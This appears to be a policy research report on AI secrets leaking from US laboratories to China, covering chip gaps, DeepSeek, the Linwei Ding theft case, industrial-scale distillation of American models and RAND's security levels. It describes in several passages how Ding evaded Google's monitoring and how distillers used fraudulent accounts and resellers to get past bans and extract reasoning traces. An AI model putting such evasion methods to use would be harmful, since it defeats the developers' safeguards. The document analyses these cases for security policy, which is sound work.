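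A four-month lag is surprisingly short for a compute gap of that size. In the main model from Whitfill and colleagues, a laboratory that always has a tenth of the leader's compute is about 21 months behind the leader if it has to find every method itself. If it could use all the leader's methods immediately and lacked only the compute for training, the same figures would put it about 11 months behind. So even perfect knowledge of American methods wouldn't explain a lag as short as four months.

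Several things could explain the difference. The model may give too much weight to compute. Chinese companies may also put more of their compute into their best models. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, and some American models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their size. Distillation also helps followers. The lag is also measured only between publicly available models, on benchmarks that developers can prepare for.

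Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in ability has too. In April 2026 it thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because American companies were building data centres very quickly while China was behind in making its own chips. After that, the gap depends partly on how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

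### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company doing well with few chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, and American technology shares fell sharply. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch's estimate for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as high.

The widely reported cost of less than $6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated at the time. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, V3 cost between about $25 million and $58 million in total. OpenAI would still have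 spent several times that on the final run of GPT-4.5 alone.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the weaknesses of their H800 chips. They reorganised how the chips exchange data, to make up for the slow links between them, and did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which takes less time and memory. The company also invented methods that help on any chip. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores while it generates text. Group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, scores each answer against other answers to the same problem, so developers don't have to train a second model to judge the answers.

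Later Chinese companies have done best where price matters. On OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' language models, several of the most popular are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that this is a bit misleading, since most people who use Claude, for example, probably don't get it through OpenRouter. Still, their popularity there suggests that a company with little compute can succeed by making models that are cheap to run, even if it can't make the most capable one.

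### Did scarcity slow research or make it more efficient?

Epoch AI thinks laboratories with little compute probably find new methods more slowly than the leaders. They can run fewer experiments, and they gain less from methods that work best at large scale. Leading laboratories can also run more copies of the best AI systems to help with their research. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

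As further evidence, Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Google's researchers invented the transformer on a single machine with eight chips. The company's abundant compute therefore can't fully explain why the invention happened there. Google also had some of the best researchers in the world long before there were any chip controls.

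The opposite view is that scarcity made Chinese research more inventive. A company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to look for ways to use fewer. It may also take more risks. Leading laboratories may prefer designs they know will work, because they lose a great deal of money if an untested one fails in a very large training run. A failed run costs a small laboratory less money, but the risk may not be smaller, because the run may use up just as large a share of its budget and it can afford fewer attempts.

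DeepSeek's methods are consistent with the view that scarce compute leads to efficiency, but they don't prove that scarcity was the cause. Google published multi-query attention, which serves the same purpose as DeepSeek's latent attention, in 2019, when it had no shortage of chips. Google's researchers also did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts. Every company with many customers wants models that are cheap to run, even if it has plenty of chips.

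DeepSeek was also short of chips only compared with its American rivals. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind its version of mixture-of-experts took about 60 times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of what researchers could do under a very strict limit on compute.

Both views may be partly right. A laboratory with fewer chips might make fewer discoveries overall, but a larger share of them might concern efficiency. If so, a limit on American laboratories would leave fewer secrets to steal, but the remaining ones would be unusually useful to a thief with few chips.

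Efficient methods also help companies that already have plenty of compute. DeepSeek published its methods along with its models, and the leading laboratories still read the literature and can copy whatever works. If both sides use a method that halves the compute needed for training, a company with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage. But such a method makes containment harder, since covert projects can use it too.

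### Why the comparison can't isolate compute

Chinese laboratories also build on discoveries made elsewhere. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Reproducing a result like this does not require theft. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made only limited information public. This kind of copying makes a shortage of compute look less harmful than it is, because the copier benefits from experiments that someone else ran.

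Even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep working during that time. Ideas also travel in both directions, through publications and researchers who change jobs.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips Chinese laboratories have. They could buy some before each new rule took effect, and since then they have been able to get others through smugglers or rent compute from cloud companies. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its compute. If Chinese laboratories have more compute than outsiders think, they have achieved less with each chip than it seems.

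Differences in money and talent bias the comparison the other way, because some of the Chinese lag comes from smaller budgets and lower pay rather than from the chip controls. Chinese start-ups have less money than OpenAI, so they would have had less compute even without the controls. Many companies and institutes outside China that release open models are also short of compute, though they face no such controls. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, about half as much as their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic even after adjusting for local prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

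DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded. China has many AI companies, and those that ran short of chips and achieved nothing are much less well known.

These biases are hard to correct for, because they run in opposite directions and nobody has measured most of them. A clean test would need two laboratories with equally good staff, the same access to other people's ideas and different numbers of chips. The Chinese record also doesn't show how a chip shortage affects laboratories with nobody ahead of them, which is the case that matters most for an American compute limit. Chinese companies have always been behind someone with more chips, whose successes showed them which experiments were worth running. If the United States limited its own laboratories, they would have no such successes to learn from, so the same shortage would probably slow them more than it has slowed China.

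## Recorded cases of theft and copying

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, probably in part by copying. An engineer took files from Google, and Chinese companies have reportedly trained models on the answers of American ones. These cases help show whether slower research would have left less to take and whether restricted release would have protected what was taken.

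### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. The FBI arrested him in March 2024. According to the Justice Department's press release on the first indictment, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he had uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023.

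The number of files prosecutors alleged rose from more than 500 to more than 1,000 in a new indictment in 2025. By the trial in January 2026, the total was over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. The government claimed that about 2,400 of those pages contained trade secrets.

The secrets concerned the hardware and software for training and running large models. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The list includes no model weights and no methods for making a model learn more from the same compute.

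Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This removed the authors' names and folder labels that Google's monitoring software relied on. His uploads were also harder to spot among the about six million uploads and downloads that the software tracks each day.

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed 66 of the files, and an investigator questioned Ding by video call. Ding said that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern in California swiped his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Nobody at Google noticed that his badge and his laptop were on different continents, although the company had the data to show it.

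Google discovered the rest only in late December, 19 months after the first upload, when it heard from outside the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. When the FBI searched Ding's house on January 6, he had a ticket to Beijing for the next day.

Probably no one gained much from the files. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from the files. After one job interview, a recruiter had told Ding that Google builds so much of its own technology that its engineers may not adapt well elsewhere.

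Ding's plans also depended on chips he didn't have. He and the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that had hired him, hoped to raise $5 million to $8 million. At about $30,000 per H100, that would buy fewer than 300 chips, while Ding was advertising experience with clusters of ten thousand. For his later company, he hoped state-owned partners would supply the compute.

One exchange from the trial is more worrying than the files. In August 2022, the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that they applied to the documents, but not to a person's knowledge once that person had left the job. Courts may disagree with him about the law, but monitoring software can't detect what an engineer remembers.

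In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his view, the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

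The theft convictions stood, and Ding has appealed. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. That is mild compared with the sentence of another engineer, Chenguang Gong, who received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count. According to the Justice Department, Gong had transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, and the stolen technology included sensors for detecting missile launches.

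Slower research would probably not have protected Google much. The documents Ding copied described systems that the company had spent years building, and they would all still have been on its internal network if compute had been limited in 2022. A limit introduced many years earlier might have helped more, because a company that never owned many chips would have had little reason to develop the software described in them.

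Restricting release would have made no difference, because Google had never released the documents. Ordinary security measures, such as comparing badge records with laptop locations, would have done more than either policy.

### Copying through outputs

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning about distillation by Chinese companies. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

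The agencies also named the models each company had used. The table follows the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Model it was improving | American models it allegedly copied from | Abilities it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | legal work, reasoning, agents |
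| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Claude, GPT, Gemini | software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Claude, GPT | customer service, agents |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude, Gemini | coding agents |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude, GPT | coding, agents |
| Z.ai | unspecified | Claude, GPT | step-by-step reasoning |

American companies do not offer their models in China, so the accused companies allegedly bought access from resellers, who charge a fraction of the official price and hide where requests come from. StepFun allegedly spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts. DeepSeek allegedly got models to write out their reasoning step by step, which developers try to prevent because a model trained on that reasoning can learn how to solve a problem as well as the answer.

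Part of the charge against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. SecureWorld's list of models DeepSeek targeted to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 and several versions of Claude. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only the GPT-4 versions on the list existed. The agencies may mean the updates DeepSeek later issued under the same names.

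The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Given the dates, DeepSeek could have used answers from GPT-4 for the original V3 but not answers from the later models, so the later models don't help explain why that training run was so cheap.

According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 13 million of them by MiniMax. Just Security adds that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI described a similar pattern to a US House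 committee.

These quantities are tiny compared with the text used in pretraining. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than a thousandth as much. But later in training, a small number of good examples can improve a model a great deal. According to its report on R1, DeepSeek made several smaller models much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. By that standard, 13 million exchanges is a lot, although many may have been repetitive or useless.

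The Chinese government's role in this is unclear. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the work. When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The accusation is also awkward for the American companies, because artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Laboratories routinely use distillation on their own models, but the agencies objected to the scale and deception in this case.

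People in the United States disagree about how much the copying will help the copiers in the long run. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in the April memo that foreign companies should have little confidence in models with such "fragile foundations", because American companies will get better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which supports Uren's doubts.

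Restricted release would have prevented most of this copying, including Moonshot's use of Claude Fable 5, but it would also have left Anthropic with no customers for that model.

The agencies suggested a milder measure, in which companies would give worse answers, for example with less detailed reasoning, to accounts they suspect of distillation. They would not tell the account holders, who could otherwise switch to other accounts. Some honest heavy users would probably get worse answers too.

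Slower research would also reduce what copiers can gain from distillation, but less directly. A distilled model is usually less capable than the model it copies, so slower improvement in American models would tend to slow the copies too. This works only if the slowdown reaches the models on sale. A laboratory with many unreleased models could halve its pace of research and still, for some time, release better models for others to copy.

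### The hearings of 2026

Two committees of the House of Representatives took up the subject in the summer of 2026. In July, former officials told the Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Ding case fits this complaint fairly well, since the FBI learned about Ding from Google, which had learned about him from an outsider.

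The Select Committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage in June. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said a campaign of hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise. Other witnesses and some lawmakers agreed that the United States must check the theft, but warned against treating students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," said John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports both statements.

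Yang's worry has a recent precedent in the first Trump administration's China Initiative, which included a series of prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Even in the Ding case, where the theft was real, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the charges if another country had been involved (Law360, *USA v. Ding*).

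Broad suspicion could also make the leak of research methods worse. If it drives some of the Chinese researchers at American institutions back to China, they will take what they know with them, much of it legally. A compute limit reduces what there is to steal without requiring anyone to guess which employees are disloyal, an advantage its supporters rarely mention.

### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

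Historians know more about Soviet espionage on the American atomic bomb than about any recent theft of research, because they now have confessions, decoded cables and Soviet documents. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist. He began passing information in 1941 while working on Britain's bomb project. He continued in New York, where he worked on separating the type of uranium a bomb needs, and from 1944 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

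In June 1945, more than a month before the first American test, Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he first contacted the Soviets, independently reported on the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosives, so Moscow could check one source against another.

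The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American one, in August 1949, four years after the United States. In 1951, the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), has put the saving at one to two years.

The saving was this small partly because the Soviet programme lacked materials more than it lacked a design. It needed a great deal of uranium, and reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in 1948. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, reportedly said that about a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide that Soviet teams found in Germany had saved about a year, which would be nearly as much time as several years of excellent espionage saved.

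Soviet scientists also had to repeat much of the work. Only a few people knew where the information came from, and they worried that it might be false. The others did the calculations and experiments themselves, often without knowing that someone already had the answer.

A shortage of uranium held back the Soviet nuclear programme, much as a shortage of chips holds back an AI laboratory today. The United States tried to buy up most of the world's uranium supply, a policy similar to today's chip controls. The policy didn't work for long, because the Soviet Union found ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

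The American government released nothing about the atomic bomb before August 1945, but Soviet spies got the design anyway. The government itself then showed that such a bomb was possible by destroying Hiroshima, and a few days later it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project from which Soviet scientists could learn which ways of producing uranium and plutonium had worked. Restricted release would have kept Soviet scientists from reading the Smyth Report, but it would not have stopped the spies from getting the design.

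If Los Alamos had finished its design two years later, in 1947, Fuchs could still have delivered it before the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a bomb, so the delay might have mattered less than one would expect. But Stalin gave the Soviet programme top priority only after Hiroshima, so a later American bomb would probably have meant a later Soviet effort as well. The second effect seems larger to me in principle, but historians can't test this.

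The Soviet theft of the American bomb design is an imperfect comparison for AI theft in a few ways. AI methods are mostly public or obsolete after four years, so an adversary has to keep stealing to stay current, while a 1945 bomb design still worked in 1949. Anyone with enough chips can use stolen model weights immediately, without spending years building reactors. And a company can learn a lot from a rival's model by asking it questions, whereas Soviet physicists could not have worked out the American design by watching a test.

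### Thefts that stay hidden

American codebreakers had identified Hall as a spy by 1950, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned his name only in the mid-1990s, after the government released the decoded cables. In 2019, the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, who had died four years earlier. If a spy at Los Alamos could stay publicly unknown for seventy years, the most serious AI thefts may well still be unknown in 2026.

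The thieves who end up in court are also unusually careless. Ding advertised Google's technology on a stage. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google missed most of it until someone told the company. Trained intelligence agents would presumably have done better. So states may plausibly have stolen more than anyone has reported, but this isn't evidence that they have. Google may also have improved its security since 2023.

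Companies that discover a theft have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm customers and show the thief how they noticed. They have more reason to speak up about distillation, because the accused are competitors and the accusations support the case for tighter chip controls. Anthropic's figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them against its logs.

Governments also have interests that can affect what they say about theft. After the verdict in January, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", a claim the judge later found unproven. In October, the US government sanctioned Ding's company and the Chinese investment firm that had backed it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the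 judge acquitted him of it. The Chinese government would probably deny the accusations whether or not they were true, so its denials are not strong evidence either.

Court records do not help estimate the leak fraction, because calculating it requires knowing everything useful that a laboratory had discovered and how much of that the adversary had used. The Ding trial produced a count of pages about data centres, but no evidence that anyone in China had read them.

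## Expert judgements on whether research methods can be kept secret

Court records don't give a leak fraction, so anyone who wants one has to ask people who protect secrets for a living. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) did this in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* for RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security. They asked how an adversary might obtain a laboratory's methods and what it would take to prevent that.

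### The panel

Twenty experts took part. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Most of the panel worked in security, as engineers, managers or hardware specialists. Three specialised in human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people, and only one was an AI researcher.

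The experts answered yes or no to whether each kind of attack was feasible for attackers with different resources, and whether defences would reduce the risk. RAND combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack could work, not that it would be easy. RAND compared the attack scores with the defence scores to find where its draft standards were too weak or too strict. It published no table of the scores, so readers can't tell how close the votes were.

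### Human routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a laboratory's methods. They took 38 of them from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on a method by talking about it. The list has nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
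- human intelligence
- access to data or networks by less ordinary means
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers

The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning espionage that works through people. They rated these methods, including ones that exploit careless staff and poor procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, down to an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. Such attacks take little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. Employees may also unintentionally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk.

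These ratings can't be used to estimate what fraction of research methods would leak. By RAND's definition, an amateur succeeds by learning one method from a careless engineer, but a foreign laboratory needs a steady supply of methods, and people who can use them, to keep up.

### An idea and a file

A laboratory can keep its model weights in a few guarded places. RAND's 2024 standard requires this at the second of its five security levels and above. The second level allows weights on servers but not on laptops. Methods are much harder to confine because researchers need them to do their jobs. The same training recipe may exist in code, a design document, chat messages and the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs to get it from only one of these sources.

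Stealing research secrets also requires moving far less data than stealing model weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, compares a thief who needs to move 2 terabytes a month to steal weights with one who needs 1 kilobyte a month, or about 170 words of English, to steal important secrets. Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures imply two billion. If a data centre could send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes would take 23 days, while a kilobyte would take a thousandth of a second. A limit on outgoing data can therefore give a laboratory time to notice a theft of weights, but does almost nothing to protect a secret that fits in a kilobyte.

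Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. He expected about 2,000 such employees in 2026.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how easily a method can be kept secret depends on how complicated it is, how many employees need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorise, but the most valuable methods are not always the most complicated. The experts pointed out that the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

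The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that much recent progress came from better data, and that few purely algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect. Even the biggest, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, depended heavily on good datasets. The post relies on its author's experience in the field rather than on measurements. If it is right, someone who talked to researchers without copying files would miss the data behind much of this progress. They could still learn how to build such datasets and save some of the work.

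### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five security levels for insights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. A laboratory at any level must also meet the requirements of all lower levels and protect its model weights to the corresponding standard.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main new demands on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Ordinary good practice, such as two-step logins and software that detects intruders |
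| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Sharing sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, screening of new staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with up to $10 million, a year and a state's support | Separate encryption for each compartment, two people's approval for access to the most sensitive methods, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
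| 5 | A thousand specialists with up to $1 billion, several years and a leading state's full support | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

The experts strongly agreed that any serious protection is based on dividing secrets into compartments, each open only to certain employees. A laboratory might put its model designs in one compartment and its methods for preparing data in another, so that a spy in one team can't take everything.

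RAND thinks that many AI companies probably meet the first two levels, and that the third resembles normal practice in defence contracting. Level 3 would not be enough against China, because the most capable states can each run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that only level 4 is designed to stop. RAND describes levels 1 to 4 as likely to stop most of the attacks they are meant for, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for level 5.

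The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about expensive measures at the top. Some from ordinary computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against a state. This disagreement may reflect what each group has seen in its own work. If so, the intelligence specialists are probably better judges of what a state would try, but not necessarily of whether an AI company could still function under such rules.

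### What secrecy costs

To show how compartments work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who prepares training data. Another team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the compute needed for training, and she wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

With no compartments, Dr. Chen messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone on the other team writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrative office, two researchers write an answer, a security officer checks it, and someone delivers it by hand on a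 storage device.

She gets her answer in every case, but at level 5 it might take days, and a follow-up would take days more. She also can't look at the recipe and notice something the other team has missed. RAND says strict separation is particularly hard in AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas.

At the highest security levels, employees may also have to report relationships, get approval for publications, give up some foreign travel or even live next to the laboratory. Some good researchers would probably refuse and work for a competitor instead. If the vetting rules excluded foreign citizens, an American laboratory would also lose many of its current staff.

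RAND says the constraints become noticeable at level 3 and would probably change how the whole organisation operates at levels 4 and 5, but it doesn't estimate how much they would slow research. The experts generally agreed that strong security would be expensive and that it was necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether a particular laboratory's secrets were valuable enough to justify it. The panel included only one AI researcher, so it was better qualified to judge the security measures than their effect on research.

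Strong secrecy slows research. This is a serious problem for the policy of fast research with restricted release, which needs strong secrecy to protect its unpublished methods. A company also has little reason to accept the delay if its competitors don't.

Automation might make it easier to restrict access to secrets. Dean expected that once AI systems did most of the research, a company could cut the number of people with access to its latest secrets to about 200, and later to 100. Based on the Manhattan Project, he assumed that roughly 0.5% of such people were spies or were leaking under pressure. If each person carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one leaker is over 99% among 1,000 people, 63% among 200 and still 39% among 100.

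AI systems can also leak secrets. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show an employee material they aren't allowed to see. A company can prevent this by restricting what each assistant may read, but this makes the assistant less useful for research. RAND held its workshop before agents took on much of the work at leading laboratories, so the problem probably matters more now than it did then.

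### Three rough leak fractions

RAND deliberately avoided estimating how much harm a theft would do. As part of its plan for an agreement between the United States and China to slow down AI, the AI Futures Project has made rough guesses about what share of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under three sets of rules.

| Rules | Who can see the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
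| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, because laboratories publish nearly all code, methods and experiments | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors inside a guarded site, who may go home | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site and can't communicate with the outside | about 14% |

Model weights stay protected under all three, and so do many of the large datasets under the first. This probably explains why total transparency leaks 67% and not everything. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, says that algorithms would leak entirely under these rules, while some of the data would remain secret. (A table in the post labels the three percentages as the share "defended", but its calculations treat them as the share leaked.)

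If a third of progress can't leak even when laboratories publish almost everything, leakage under the other two policies is higher when measured as a share of the progress that could leak. That share is about 70% under filtered transparency, mainly because researchers go home and talk, and about a fifth under the strictest rules. This calculation assumes that the same third stays protected in each case, which the AI Futures Project doesn't say.

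The group calls these estimates very rough, says its members aren't security experts, and invites people who are to make better ones. The estimates also don't specify how long the leaks would take, although a method that leaks after three years is worth much less than one that leaks after three weeks. They describe research under a treaty, with foreign auditors on site, so they are not estimates of what China gets from American companies today. Companies now let their researchers go home and talk to friends, as under filtered transparency, but they have no foreign auditors and probably have weaker security.

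The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency despite the leaks. It worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and thinks outside scientists need to see the research to catch mistakes. Under the strictest secrecy rules, governments would depend on a small group of people whose reasoning nobody else could check. Secrecy may therefore reduce safety as well as slow research.

### A warning from 2024

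Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting methods in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that within a few years the laboratories' algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but that they were on course to leak the most important ones to China within one or two years.

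He also thought that the secrets could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He gave the example of trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though employees told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to destroy a firm's advantage. The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms mostly worry about competitors, not a large state's intelligence service. Many also pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for a while, whereas California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, largely refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

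Aschenbrenner accepted that security might slow research by 10%, but argued that keeping 90% of the speed was better than having everything stolen. The AI Futures Project's guesses about leaks give a less extreme comparison. A laboratory that works at full speed and leaks 47% of its progress keeps 53% for itself. If it leaked only 14%, it could work at 62% of its old speed and still keep as much. Strict secrecy would therefore help a country keep its lead if it slowed research by less than about 38%. It would help containment even more, because even at that slower speed the amount leaked would fall by about four fifths. But both leak fractions are very uncertain, and nobody knows whether the strictest rules would slow research by 10% or by 60%.

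The next big advance that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect in 2024 was largely reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published a method for it only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, though nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole it. The US government has become more involved since 2024. In 2026 the White House promised to warn AI companies about foreign copying and to work with them on better defences, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

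There is also some evidence that secrets matter less than Aschenbrenner expected. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of training compute from the effects of methods shared across the industry, methods specific to one developer, and differences between individual models. For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Methods mattered much more for smaller models, where the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did.

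Mertens and colleagues likely overstate how much compute contributed to progress in the best models. They measure progress from Meta's Llama 2 70B and find that the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. But GPT-4 was already available when Llama 2 came out, and OpenAI had trained it with far more compute. Starting from GPT-4 would make the growth in compute much smaller, and better methods would explain more of the progress. Their statistical model also tends to count gains from methods that work best at large scale as gains from compute. Still, a thief who wants a good small model seems to have more to gain from stolen methods than one who wants to build the best model in the world, which makes containment harder.

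Chinese models lag only a short time behind American ones. This could mean that the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared, or that they were never worth years of progress, so the short lag doesn't settle whether he was right.

### Slower research and the leak fraction

The amount that leaks is a laboratory's progress multiplied by the fraction of that progress that leaks. Slower research clearly means less progress, but neither RAND nor the AI Futures Project has studied whether it also changes the fraction, so what follows is inference.

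Most of the weaknesses the RAND experts described have little to do with the speed of research. For example, an employee who talks too much at parties will do so whether the laboratory makes ten discoveries a month or five. A slowdown alone should therefore not much change the chance that any given secret leaks in a given month.

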